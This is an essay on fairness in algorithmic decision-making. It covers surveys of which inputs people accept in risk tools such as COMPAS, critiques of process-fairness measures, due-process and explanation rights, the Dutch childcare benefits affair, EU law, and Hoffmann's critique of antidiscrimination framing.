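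Unfairness is also submodular, which means that a feature never adds more unfairness to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. In the example, raters 3, 4 and 5 object to age, so using age alone raises unfairness from 0 to 0.6. If the classifier already uses prior offences, adding age raises unfairness only from 0.2 to 0.6, because rater 5 has already objected and is counted only once.

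This is useful because the number of possible classifiers doubles with every feature. Nine features allow 512 sets, but 30 allow about 1.1 billion, which is too many to try. Since a feature adds the most unfairness when it is used alone, an algorithm can put an upper limit on the unfairness of a large set by adding up the unfairness of each feature by itself, without testing every combination. Gains in accuracy also tend to shrink as the set grows, because a new feature often repeats information the others already contain.

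Grgić-Hlača and colleagues could therefore use fast methods that Iyer and Bilmes designed for such problems in 2013. These can search for the most accurate classifier within a limit on unfairness, or for the fairest one above a minimum accuracy. Their mathematical guarantees do not strictly apply here, because accuracy has diminishing returns only approximately. But wherever the researchers could check every possible set of features, the fast methods came very close to the best one. The search for the fairest classifier sometimes fell short of the minimum accuracy, by at most 0.6 percentage points.

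The proof works for all three measures only because the researchers test each feature's effects separately from the others. An earlier workshop version, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues' *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), made the test depend on the classifier's other features. Adding one feature could then make another improve accuracy, so more raters might accept that other feature and the score could go up. The 2018 definition rules this out, but under it a feature can count as improving accuracy, and gain supporters for that reason, even if it adds nothing to the features already in use.

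### What people accepted

For the 2018 paper, 200 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, rated each feature. They answered yes or no to three questions:

- whether it is fair to use this information
- whether it is fair if it makes the prediction more accurate
- whether it is fair if it makes one group, such as African Americans, more likely than another to be wrongly predicted to reoffend

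The researchers left "fair" undefined because they wanted respondents' intuitive sense of it. They removed the respondents, under 5%, whose answers made little sense, such as those who accepted a feature only if it did not improve accuracy.

The workers rated nine features from ProPublica's COMPAS data and 30 from the records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped and investigated people they suspected of a crime. The task with the stop-and-frisk data was to predict whether the person stopped was carrying an illegal weapon.

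The workshop version, with 100 workers, gives exact shares for the COMPAS features. Its third question was slightly different in that workers had to suppose the feature made Black people more likely than white people to be assessed as high risk.

| Feature | Fair to use | Fair if it increases disparity | Fair if more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 71% | 92% |
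| Degree of the charge | 85% | 69% | 91% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 61% | 80% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 53% | 71% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 52% | 69% |
| Age | 44% | 32% | 61% |
| Gender | 26% | 24% | 55% |
| Race | 21% | 17% | 42% |

The larger survey found the same three tiers. Workers were most supportive of using the current charge and the adult record, less supportive of using the juvenile record, and least supportive of using age, gender and race. The ranking hardly depended on which question they answered, but the level of support did. When the question stipulated that a feature would improve accuracy, support for using race doubled, and support for using age and gender rose from a minority of workers to a majority.

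The ratings for stop-and-frisk followed a similar pattern. Workers rated suspicion of violent crime as fairer to use than "acting furtively", and both as fairer than sex or race. But they accepted one feature that people cannot choose, whether someone fits the description of a suspect.

Men and women gave broadly similar answers, as did workers of different races. Answers differed more by political views. Workers who called themselves very conservative rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and the very liberal workers were put off much more by learning that a feature increased disparity.

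### What it costs in accuracy

The researchers trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible sets of COMPAS features. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. The workshop version reports these results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Feature-apriori fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 55.6% | 1.00 |
| Prior offences only | 63.0% | 0.95 |
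| Most accurate | 68.1% | 0.12 |

Prior offences alone provide about 60% of the improvement in accuracy gained from using all the data. The most accurate classifier also uses age, gender, race and two kinds of juvenile offence, but only 12% of workers accepted all of them. The best classifier without age, gender and race was 64.5% accurate and made about 36 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate one.

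In the 2018 paper, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues raised the limit on unfairness step by step and searched for the most accurate classifier at each limit. At a limit of 0, the search selected no features. Accuracy rose sharply when the search added prior offences, then slowly as it added the charge and juvenile felonies. At a limit of 0.55, where at least 45% of the workers must still accept every feature used, accuracy jumped again as the search added age and dropped everything else except prior offences. Higher limits improved accuracy little. A designer who tolerates more unfairness may therefore end up replacing features as well as adding them.

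For stop-and-frisk, the researchers trained a classifier on every subset of the 16 most informative features, 65,536 in all, and found an even clearer loss of accuracy at high levels of process fairness. They contrast this with earlier work that made error rates much more equal with little loss of accuracy. On both datasets, classifiers with high process fairness also had fairly equal error rates, though the researchers do not expect this to hold everywhere.

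### Why people object

The ProPublica data contain only a few of the facts that COMPAS uses. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, took ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire itself and asked people whether a court could fairly use them in bail decisions. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The Mechanical Turk workers answered as follows (the rest were neutral):

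| Information | Fair | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

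Most workers thought it unfair to use half of these ten inputs. None of the ten is race or sex, so antidiscrimination law does not restrict their use, and an ordinary check for discrimination would not explain the workers' objections. Two-thirds of the workers would side with the man whose father had a criminal record.

To find out why people objected, the study expanded the earlier list of concerns from four to eight. Respondents also rated whether a feature causes the risky behaviour, whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle, whether using it harms legally protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group causes the feature. For example, a person's friends might have criminal records because longer sentences in the neighbourhood have given more people records.

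Relevance had the largest effect, with each extra point on a seven-point scale multiplying the odds that someone would call a feature fair by 2.47. People were also more likely to call a feature fair if they thought it was reliable, chosen or a cause of the outcome, and less likely if they thought it could create a vicious cycle. Privacy had a small effect. The two properties connected with discrimination had no clear effect after controlling for the others.

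A single formula, using only the eight ratings, predicted whether a worker would call a feature fair 88% of the time. Always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. The formula also worked well for most individuals, which suggests that workers weighed the eight properties in similar ways. They disagreed mainly about which properties a feature had, and most of all about the causal ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find this encouraging because, if people share their moral reasoning and differ over facts, better data might bring them closer to agreement.

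The evidence does not fully support that hope. The property that mattered most was whether information is "relevant for making this decision", and relevance is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks a court should not hold a father's record against his son may call the record irrelevant for that very reason, even if it is statistically predictive. A control survey without the fairness questions produced nearly the same property ratings, so asking about fairness did not distort them much, but the ratings could still have reflected moral judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not claim that the shared way of reasoning is objectively true, and they expect it to vary with a society's norms.

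### Later surveys

Later research found a similar ranking of features. In December 2021 Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 329 Americans about eight of the ProPublica features. Respondents again rated the current charge and adult record as the fairest to use, and age, gender and race as the least fair. People of all political views ranked the features in nearly the same order, but the most conservative rated them about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the most liberal. According to the same paper, Albach and Wright found that judgments were mostly consistent across bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid.

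Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked American graduates a similar question. They found that 91.5% would let a tool for predicting reoffending use criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. These features ranked in the same order in the 2016 workshop survey. Support for using race and sex was lower than in 2016, but the question and sample differed, so opinion may not have changed.

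People facing other kinds of decisions also think about fairness this way. In a study of loan applications, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 12 participants defined fairness by which features the model used, and 14 by its results. One participant wanted to exclude gender, telephone and loan purpose, and keep only features that indicated whether the applicant could repay.

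### Selecting features without a survey

A survey takes time and money, and a designer needs a new one for every task. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, replaced it with a calculation. Their method judges each possible new feature by how much it improves

accuracy − weight × unfairness

The designer sets the weight. At 0 only accuracy matters, and the higher the weight, the more accuracy a feature must add to offset any unfairness it introduces. Belitz and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, with three kinds of classifier and six statistical definitions of unfairness. A higher weight reduced unfairness in most combinations, and the method chose sensitive features less often. Accuracy also fell, generally in proportion. In a few combinations, which had little unfairness to begin with, changing the weight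 affected neither unfairness nor accuracy.

The method is procedural only in that it controls which features the model uses. All six definitions of unfairness are statistical, so the method counts a feature as unfair only if it makes those statistics worse. It would allow a father's criminal record if that feature affected both groups equally, no matter how many people thought it was wrong to use.

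### A perfect score for knowing nothing

A classifier with no features gives everyone the same prediction and has a process fairness of 1. A court that detained every defendant without looking at any of them would get the same score. In the workshop version, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier with no features gives a court no information about who will reoffend. They balance process fairness against accuracy, and setting a minimum accuracy rules out this classifier.

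As an account of fair procedure, the measure is one-sided, because people can also object to what a decision leaves out. A defendant who has held the same job for ten years and never missed a court date may think it unfair for a tool to ignore both facts. Yet removing them can never lower the tool's process fairness, because of the same monotonicity that makes the search for features fast.

### Whose opinions count

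If nine in ten raters approved of using race, a classifier that used only race would have a process fairness of 0.9. *Algorithmic Fairness: Not a Purely Technical but Socio-Technical Property* (2025) raises a similar objection, that relying on users' perceptions may bring in prejudice or hidden discrimination. The workshop survey gives some reason to worry about this, since 42% of the workers would accept the use of race if it improved accuracy, and only three of the 100 workers were Black, although the question was about a tool used on defendants about half of whom were Black.

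Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that researchers could use the same method with any group, including experts in the field, and they do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask. This makes the measure flexible, but whoever runs the survey still has to make the hardest choice, which is whom to ask.

The 2021 survey shows that it matters whose views are counted. Respondents who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They made up less than 15% of the sample, even though the researchers had specifically tried to recruit people with experience of the courts. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that bodies overseeing such algorithms should include people with first-hand experience of the decisions in question and people with different political views. Including people with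 that experience would add knowledge that the general public lacks, but it would leave open how much weight their objections should carry when the majority disagrees.

### One feature at a time

Raters in the survey judged each feature separately. A rater counts as accepting a set of features if she accepts each one, even if she would object to using them together. For example, she might accept the use of a defendant's neighbourhood or his type of work alone, but object to using both because together they reveal his race.

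People may also reject a feature in the abstract and then rely on it when they think about a particular case. In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed participants pairs of defendants with similar criminal records, one rated high risk and the other low, and asked whether the difference was fair. Some participants also saw the defendants' ages. One of them objected to a high-risk rating because a conviction might be more than 20 years old, and wrote that the person's "age must be considered". Participants mentioned age in 66 written explanations, and in 62% of these they used it to justify the difference in ratings, often arguing that younger people are less mature or have more years ahead in which to offend. Yet only about a third of all participants thought that age should be an input.

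The question about disparity partly addresses the problem of proxies, which are features that stand in for race or another sensitive trait. If neighbourhood acts as a proxy for race and widens the gap in error rates, people can withdraw their approval of using it. But the researchers test each feature alone, so they can miss a gap that appears only when several features are used together.

Raters also judge a feature by its description. Nearly everyone accepts "number of prior offences", which sounds like a record of what the defendant chose to do. The number also depends on where the police patrol and whom they arrest, and raters who considered this might answer differently.

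### What the classifier does with its inputs

Two classifiers with the same features always have the same process fairness, even if one gives more weight to one juvenile misdemeanour than to ten adult felonies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore argue that the measure does not assess the decision process itself. They also object that human ratings are expensive, hard to extend to new tasks and liable to vary between populations.

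Their alternative pairs similar people from two groups, such as Black defendants and others, and estimates how much each feature pushed each person's prediction up or down. It then tests whether the pattern of these contributions differs between the groups. If the difference is statistically significant, the model counts as procedurally unfair. The method can also identify the features responsible. On artificial data, it identified both the sensitive feature and its proxy every time. On a census dataset, it always flagged both sex and a "relationship" feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". On most of the datasets, though, the flagged features varied somewhat between runs.

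Wang and colleagues present a model trained on the COMPAS data as a counterexample to the earlier definition. By the workshop survey, any classifier that used race could have a feature-apriori fairness of at most 0.21. The model had access to race, and its rate of positive predictions differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. But the test found no significant difference in how it reached its predictions for similar people from the two groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that using an unfair feature does not make a model's process unfair.

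The example shows that the two measures differ, but not that the earlier one is wrong. Someone who thinks a court should not consider race at all can still object to a model that gives race little weight. The test also normally uses only 100 pairs, and failing to detect a difference among them does not prove that there is none. When Wang and colleagues used fewer pairs, the test missed unfairness that they had deliberately built into the models.

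Like the outcome metrics, their measure compares groups, so a model passes if it counts a father's criminal record against Black and white defendants in the same way. The survey-based measure, despite its faults, does reflect the objection of the man in the bail example.

Neither measure would help the defendant if the court's record of his offences were wrong. Nearly everyone accepts prior offences as an input, so a classifier that uses them keeps its high fairness score even if someone else committed one of the offences in his file.

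## What a person facing a decision is owed: reasons, a hearing and an appeal

If a defendant's file lists an offence that someone else committed, he needs to know that the court is relying on it, and he needs a way to get the record corrected. Equal error rates for white and Black defendants in the court's tool do not help him. His complaint is non-comparative, meaning that it does not depend on how others are treated. A system can wrong everyone it judges in this way and still pass every test of equality between groups.

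In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Defendants could still have objected that they had no way to understand or challenge their scores, or that the state should not jail people for crimes they have not committed. American constitutional law roughly separates these objections from complaints about disparity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equal protection clause mostly covers people treated worse than others, and the due process clause mostly covers people treated worse than they should be.

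### Why people care how a decision is made

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the experimental study of procedural fairness and summarized their work in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They staged legal disputes in the laboratory. In some, each side had its own advocate to present evidence, and in others an investigator working for the court gathered it. Participants generally rated the first procedure fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will often let a third party decide a dispute as long as they control the process, meaning the evidence and arguments the third party hears.

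They thought people wanted this control because it would help them get a fair result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that this was only part of the reason. In their experiment, some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set them a work target, some could give it only after the target was final, and some could not give it at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still rated it fairer than did those who never spoke.

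In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria that people use to judge a procedure. The table compares them with a typical audit of a tool's error rates by group.

| Leventhal's criterion | What it requires | What the audit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same procedure for everyone, and over time | Partly: equal group rates can hide unequal treatment of similar individuals |
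| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions among decision-makers | Partly: a gap may point to prejudice, but the audit gives no information about financial interests |
| Accuracy | Good information and well-informed judgment | Partly: it counts wrong predictions but takes the records as correct |
| Correctability | A way to change or reverse bad decisions | Nothing |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns and values of the groups affected | Nothing |
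| Ethicality | Respect for basic moral standards, such as those against deception and invasion of privacy | Nothing |

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' surveys of which inputs people consider fair provide some information about representativeness and ethicality. Neither the surveys nor the audit would show whether the defendant with the wrong offence in his file could get it removed.

Leventhal described how people judge fairness, and those judgments can be mistaken. The students who spoke too late were more satisfied than those who never spoke, so an institution might please people with a hearing it intends to ignore. Showing that institutions owe people a real hearing also requires a legal or moral argument.

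### Due process when a program decides

American agencies must normally tell people why they intend to take away a benefit and give them a chance to respond. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation was undermining these protections, and also the separate procedures by which agencies make rules. In Colorado, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Each mistake in effect changed the state's policy, although no official had proposed the change and the public had not had a chance to comment.

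Citron wanted such systems to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that people could find out what to dispute. Officials who heard appeals would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. Citron also wanted agencies to train these officials to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence.

In later work summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Calo and Citron added that legislatures give agencies power partly because their staff are experts. An agency that hands its decisions to an algorithm without safeguards may lose that justification. One possible reply, the entry suggests, is that a more accurate algorithm might itself supply the expertise. But accuracy would not give a programmer the authority to decide who should qualify for a benefit.

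### Explanations that people can use

Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid much more attention to how algorithms can be explained than to why they should be. One common answer is that people need explanations to find and correct errors. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) develops this into a broader argument in *The Right to Explanation*.

One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The city used its results when deciding whom to fire, but the model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find no one to explain why they had lost their jobs. Vredenburgh argues that this deprived them of informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. People need this ability to have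 a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and hold officials to account for mistakes.

In her view, an interest supports a right only if the interest is important and under threat, the right is necessary to protect it, and the burden of the right is tolerable. The interest in informed self-advocacy is important enough when people are subject to others' power in an institution they cannot realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices are clear cases, and so are some private companies that control access to important goods such as credit.

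Vredenburgh has fairly general explanations in mind. To challenge a decision, people need to know the rule behind it and the main reasons for that rule. To plan ahead, they also need to know what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, for example what helps borrowers repay their loans. An institution can give both kinds of explanation without tracing one person's score through its computer code.

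An Australian case shows that a general explanation can be enough for people to correct mistakes. The government sent welfare debt notices based on a calculation that spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. People with seasonal or insecure work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicized the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing exactly how the program had handled their own case.

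Vredenburgh also considers whether evidence of unfairness would be enough without an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that evidence. Most applicants who learned they had scored "red" would not know they had anything to complain about. They would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant to the job before they could see that its reasons were weak.

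Vredenburgh adds that people can use an explanation to overturn a decision only if they have somewhere to appeal, and that they cannot make good use of an appeal without knowing whether they have grounds for one. A regulator that requires only explanations or only appeals may therefore achieve very little.

### Rules that people can follow

In criminal justice, people need to know in advance what will count against them. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* starts from the idea that law must be public, clear and prospective (applying only to what people do after it is made), because otherwise people cannot choose to comply. A risk score raises a problem here because it is based on how other people with similar characteristics behaved.

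Jorgensen does not object to statistics as such. She argues that the state must be able to justify its procedures to each person who is subject to them, and that one person's wrongdoing does not weaken another's claim against extra burdens. A general fall in crime therefore cannot justify heavier burdens on people who did nothing to incur them. She sets three conditions for using a fact as a predictor in criminal law:

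- People must be able to control it.
- It must be clear that the authorities use it, so that people can avoid it or argue against it.
- Any extra burdens that people cannot avoid must be outweighed by benefits to those same people.

A father's criminal record fails the first condition, as do age, sex and race. In practice, so do living in a high-crime neighbourhood and having had a poor education. Many risk tools would have to change substantially to comply. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, reports that parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence can also raise an offender's score, and that the developers and users of these tools do not widely publicize this.

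A common objection to the second condition is that people will game a predictor once they know about it. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the predictor is loosely connected to crime and people can easily change it without changing their real risk. For example, if the police announce that they look into large purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can be used in bombs, people who stop buying it to avoid suspicion will also find it harder to build a bomb. She is more worried about machine-learning systems that find unexpected patterns in large datasets. Such a system can cast suspicion on people for something they did when everyone considered it harmless, much like a retroactive law.

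Jorgensen concedes that once a developer removes every fact these conditions forbid, the remaining facts may predict too little to justify using the tool, especially for street crime. She sees more promise in predicting financial crime, where each offence tends to have more victims and suspects are usually wealthier, so extra scrutiny does them less harm.

She is also wary of using scores only to release low-scoring people, because this would favour those without signs of disadvantage and could weaken the political pressure to help everyone else. This part of her argument is harder to accept, because without such releases some defendants who could have gone home would stay in jail, and they too could ask the state to justify its procedure to them individually.

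In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work and rejects predictive punishment altogether. She argues that it is incompatible with negative retributivism, the view that nobody should be punished more than they deserve.

### Reasons as a form of respect

If a decision is correct and a person could have done nothing to change it, most of these instrumental reasons for explaining it no longer apply. Many people would still feel wronged if the decision-maker refused to give a reason. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage in which Plato describes doctors who treat slaves, prescribing as they see fit without explaining the illness or listening to the patient. Even if the medicine works, the doctor has treated the patient as someone whose understanding does not matter.

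*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) traces this kind of complaint to duties of consideration. A parole board, for example, has a duty to the prisoner to inform itself properly about his case and to give what it learns proper weight. If the board relies on a system it does not understand, it may fail in this duty even when the system is accurate. Explaining the decision afterwards would not make up for the failure, because the board owed the prisoner proper consideration before it decided.

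This account applies even when an explanation would not improve the result, but it is harder to turn into a rule. Checking whether an official really considered the case is much harder than checking whether an office sent a letter giving reasons.

### Whether some decisions need a human

Duties of consideration may also imply that a person must make certain decisions. The philosopher Linda Eggert, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, argues that machines lack moral receptiveness, the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. In her account, this includes noticing what matters morally, weighing conflicting considerations, and caring about getting the decision right. A program can follow rules that someone else derived from moral principles, but it is not troubled by the possibility of jailing an innocent person. Eggert accepts that this matters much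 more in criminal sentencing than in sorting recycling.

*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) goes further, arguing that in some cases where a person's life or liberty is at stake, a decision by a machine would itself be an injustice, even if human experts agreed with it. Its reason is that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision, so better or more transparent AI would not solve the problem.

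The argument is most convincing when the decision expresses a moral judgment, as a criminal sentence does. It is weaker when the person mainly wants the right answer. For example, a patient may reasonably prefer an accurate diagnosis from a machine to a less accurate one from a caring doctor.

It also assumes that the human decision-maker exercises these abilities. Narayanan notes that companies often sell prediction tools with the promise of full automation and then, when errors arise, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision. An official who approves every recommendation without thinking is no more receptive than the software.

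### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, thousands of families suffered serious harm from a system that involved officials, an algorithm and the courts. The main official account is *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which a parliamentary committee published in December 2020.

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs. The tax administration paid this benefit in advance and checked later whether parents were entitled to it. From 2013 its benefits office used a model that learned from past cases to score the risk that an application was incorrect, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Separately, the office investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud and stopped payments to their clients.

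A small mistake could be ruinous. Officials interpreted the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare fees might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

The Dutch National Ombudsman had described some of these failures in 2017, in a report on 232 families. The benefits office had stopped their benefits before establishing whether each family was entitled to them. It asked parents for documents, then told them their evidence was insufficient without making clear what was missing. Parents who objected often waited far longer for an answer than the law allowed.

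Narayanan cites the affair as an example of automated fraud accusations with no opportunity for appeal. The parents could formally appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation, so judges often left the full debt in place even when the mistake was small. The parliamentary committee concluded that lawmakers, the tax administration and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021.

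Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had recognized around 40,000 of them as victims.

In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had also used applicants' nationality in ways that were unlawful and discriminatory. Whether someone was a Dutch citizen affected their score in the risk model, and the office used nationality when looking for organized fraud.

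Fixing either failure would have left the other in place. If the office had removed nationality from the model, it might have checked Dutch citizens and foreigners at more equal rates, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have faced the same enormous debt. Far fewer parents would have been ruined if the office had given them all clear reasons and a fair appeal, but it would still have singled out foreigners for investigation. An audit comparing groups could have detected the discrimination but would have revealed little about the all-or-nothing rule, because that rule applied to everyone.

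The two failures also made each other worse. Parents who did not know why the office had selected them could not challenge its use of nationality, and the applicants it unfairly selected then faced a procedure with almost no way out.

### Whether explanations are worth the cost

According to Narayanan, developers and institutions resist explanations and appeals partly because they require staff. Saving on staff is often the point of automating a decision. Appeals can also favour people who have money, education or, as Kyle Behm did, a lawyer in the family.

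In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that what due process requires depends on how much the person stands to lose, how likely an error is, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Under this test, an agency has a much weaker case for refusing a hearing to someone who may lose their home than to someone disputing a small fee.

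Vredenburgh proposes free experts and advocates to deal with inequality. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. A caseworker can explain such a notice and help the person contest it. An adviser who sees hundreds of cases may also notice a pattern that no single applicant could. Paying these advisers would use up some of the money saved by automation, but could prevent expensive mistakes.

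Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision about them. An explanation may be superfluous or impossible to obtain, or there may be a better way to achieve the same aim. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. It is hard to know how rare they are, though, because many people who get no explanation never find out that a decision about them was unjustified.

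Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can readily provide the explanations people want, and suggests judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes can show whether a system works well overall, but a parent could not learn from them why the tax office is demanding money from her. Vredenburgh thinks a simplified description of a complex model is often good enough, but recognizes it can mislead people into thinking they understand a decision. When a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out a system so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. She would allow vaguer explanations when an institution distributes benefits to which nobody has a prior claim, such as jobs.

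### Whether human judges are any better

Human judges can also be biased, and no one can directly inspect their reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a study of bail in Kentucky in which Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from a risk tool's recommendation and demand cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. If an algorithm is less biased than the judge it replaces, insisting on a human decision could make defendants worse off.

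This is a strong objection to the claim that a human decision is always fairer, but a weaker one to explanations and appeals, which exist partly because human officials make mistakes and abuse their power. A higher court can check whether a judge's stated reasons are consistent with the law and the evidence without knowing what went on in the judge's brain. Philosophers disagree about whether algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people, but defendants need at least an equivalent safeguard when a score replaces a judge's reasons.

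Accuracy is the other main argument for accepting an opaque system. The New York bail simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could help courts jail far fewer people with no increase in crime. If a more transparent system could not achieve this, insisting on transparency would mean jailing thousands of people unnecessarily.

Jorgensen replies that criminal courts may not have to choose between accuracy and a procedure that people can understand. COMPAS was right about 68% of the time, according to its developer. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a simple formula using seven facts about a defendant did about as well, and that one using only age and previous convictions did better than both. A court could explain either formula to a defendant in a few minutes. But if newer models prove much more accurate than simple ones, this reply will fail, and courts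 will have to decide how many wrong decisions to accept for the sake of an understandable procedure. The simple formulas also rely on age, which Jorgensen's own first condition excludes.

### What European law requires

European Union law already gives people some of these protections. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* describes the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act and its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as safeguards for both fair results and fair procedures.

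Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented, but the person can then contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

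Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice have clarified the position. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a case about a German credit agency, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Otherwise the agency could have said the lender made the decision, and the lender could have said it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

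The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her personal data. The explanation has to be intelligible, so sending her a complex formula would not be enough. An explanation might, for example, show how different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

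Article 86 of the AI Act would extend the right to decisions that a human makes with the help of AI. It covers most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

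The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the first of the new dates is 2 December 2027. The right to explanation is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so people probably won't be able to rely on it in practice until then.

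## Hoffmann: what fairness research inherits from antidiscrimination law

Americans who want to make algorithms fairer have borrowed from antidiscrimination law as well as from due process. In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) argues that they have also borrowed that law's weaknesses. Legal critics had long complained that American courts looked for individual wrongdoers, examined one kind of disadvantage at a time, and focused on a narrow set of goods. They thought this was why the law left social hierarchies largely intact. Hoffmann finds the same habits in fairness research and expects similar results.

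This argument by analogy holds only if researchers share these habits, the habits are what held the law back, and software offers no way around them that courts lacked.

### Looking for someone to blame

*Legitimizing Racial Discrimination through Antidiscrimination Law* (Freeman, 1978) distinguishes two views of racial discrimination. From the victim's perspective, it is a set of conditions, such as unemployment, poverty and poor housing, and it lasts until those conditions end. From the perpetrator's perspective, it is something particular people do, and the law only has to stop them. Freeman argued that the US Supreme Court had almost always taken the perpetrator's perspective.

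The Court did so through the ideas of fault and causation. Fault meant that victims had to find someone who intended to discriminate. Everyone else could consider themselves innocent and resent sharing the burden of a remedy. Causation meant that victims also had to show that this person's conduct had caused their situation. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), for example, lower courts had found that Detroit's schools were unlawfully segregated. A trial judge concluded that the city's schools would be all Black within a few years unless the remedy included the mostly white suburbs. The Supreme Court rejected that remedy because no one had shown that a violation in one district had caused segregation in another.

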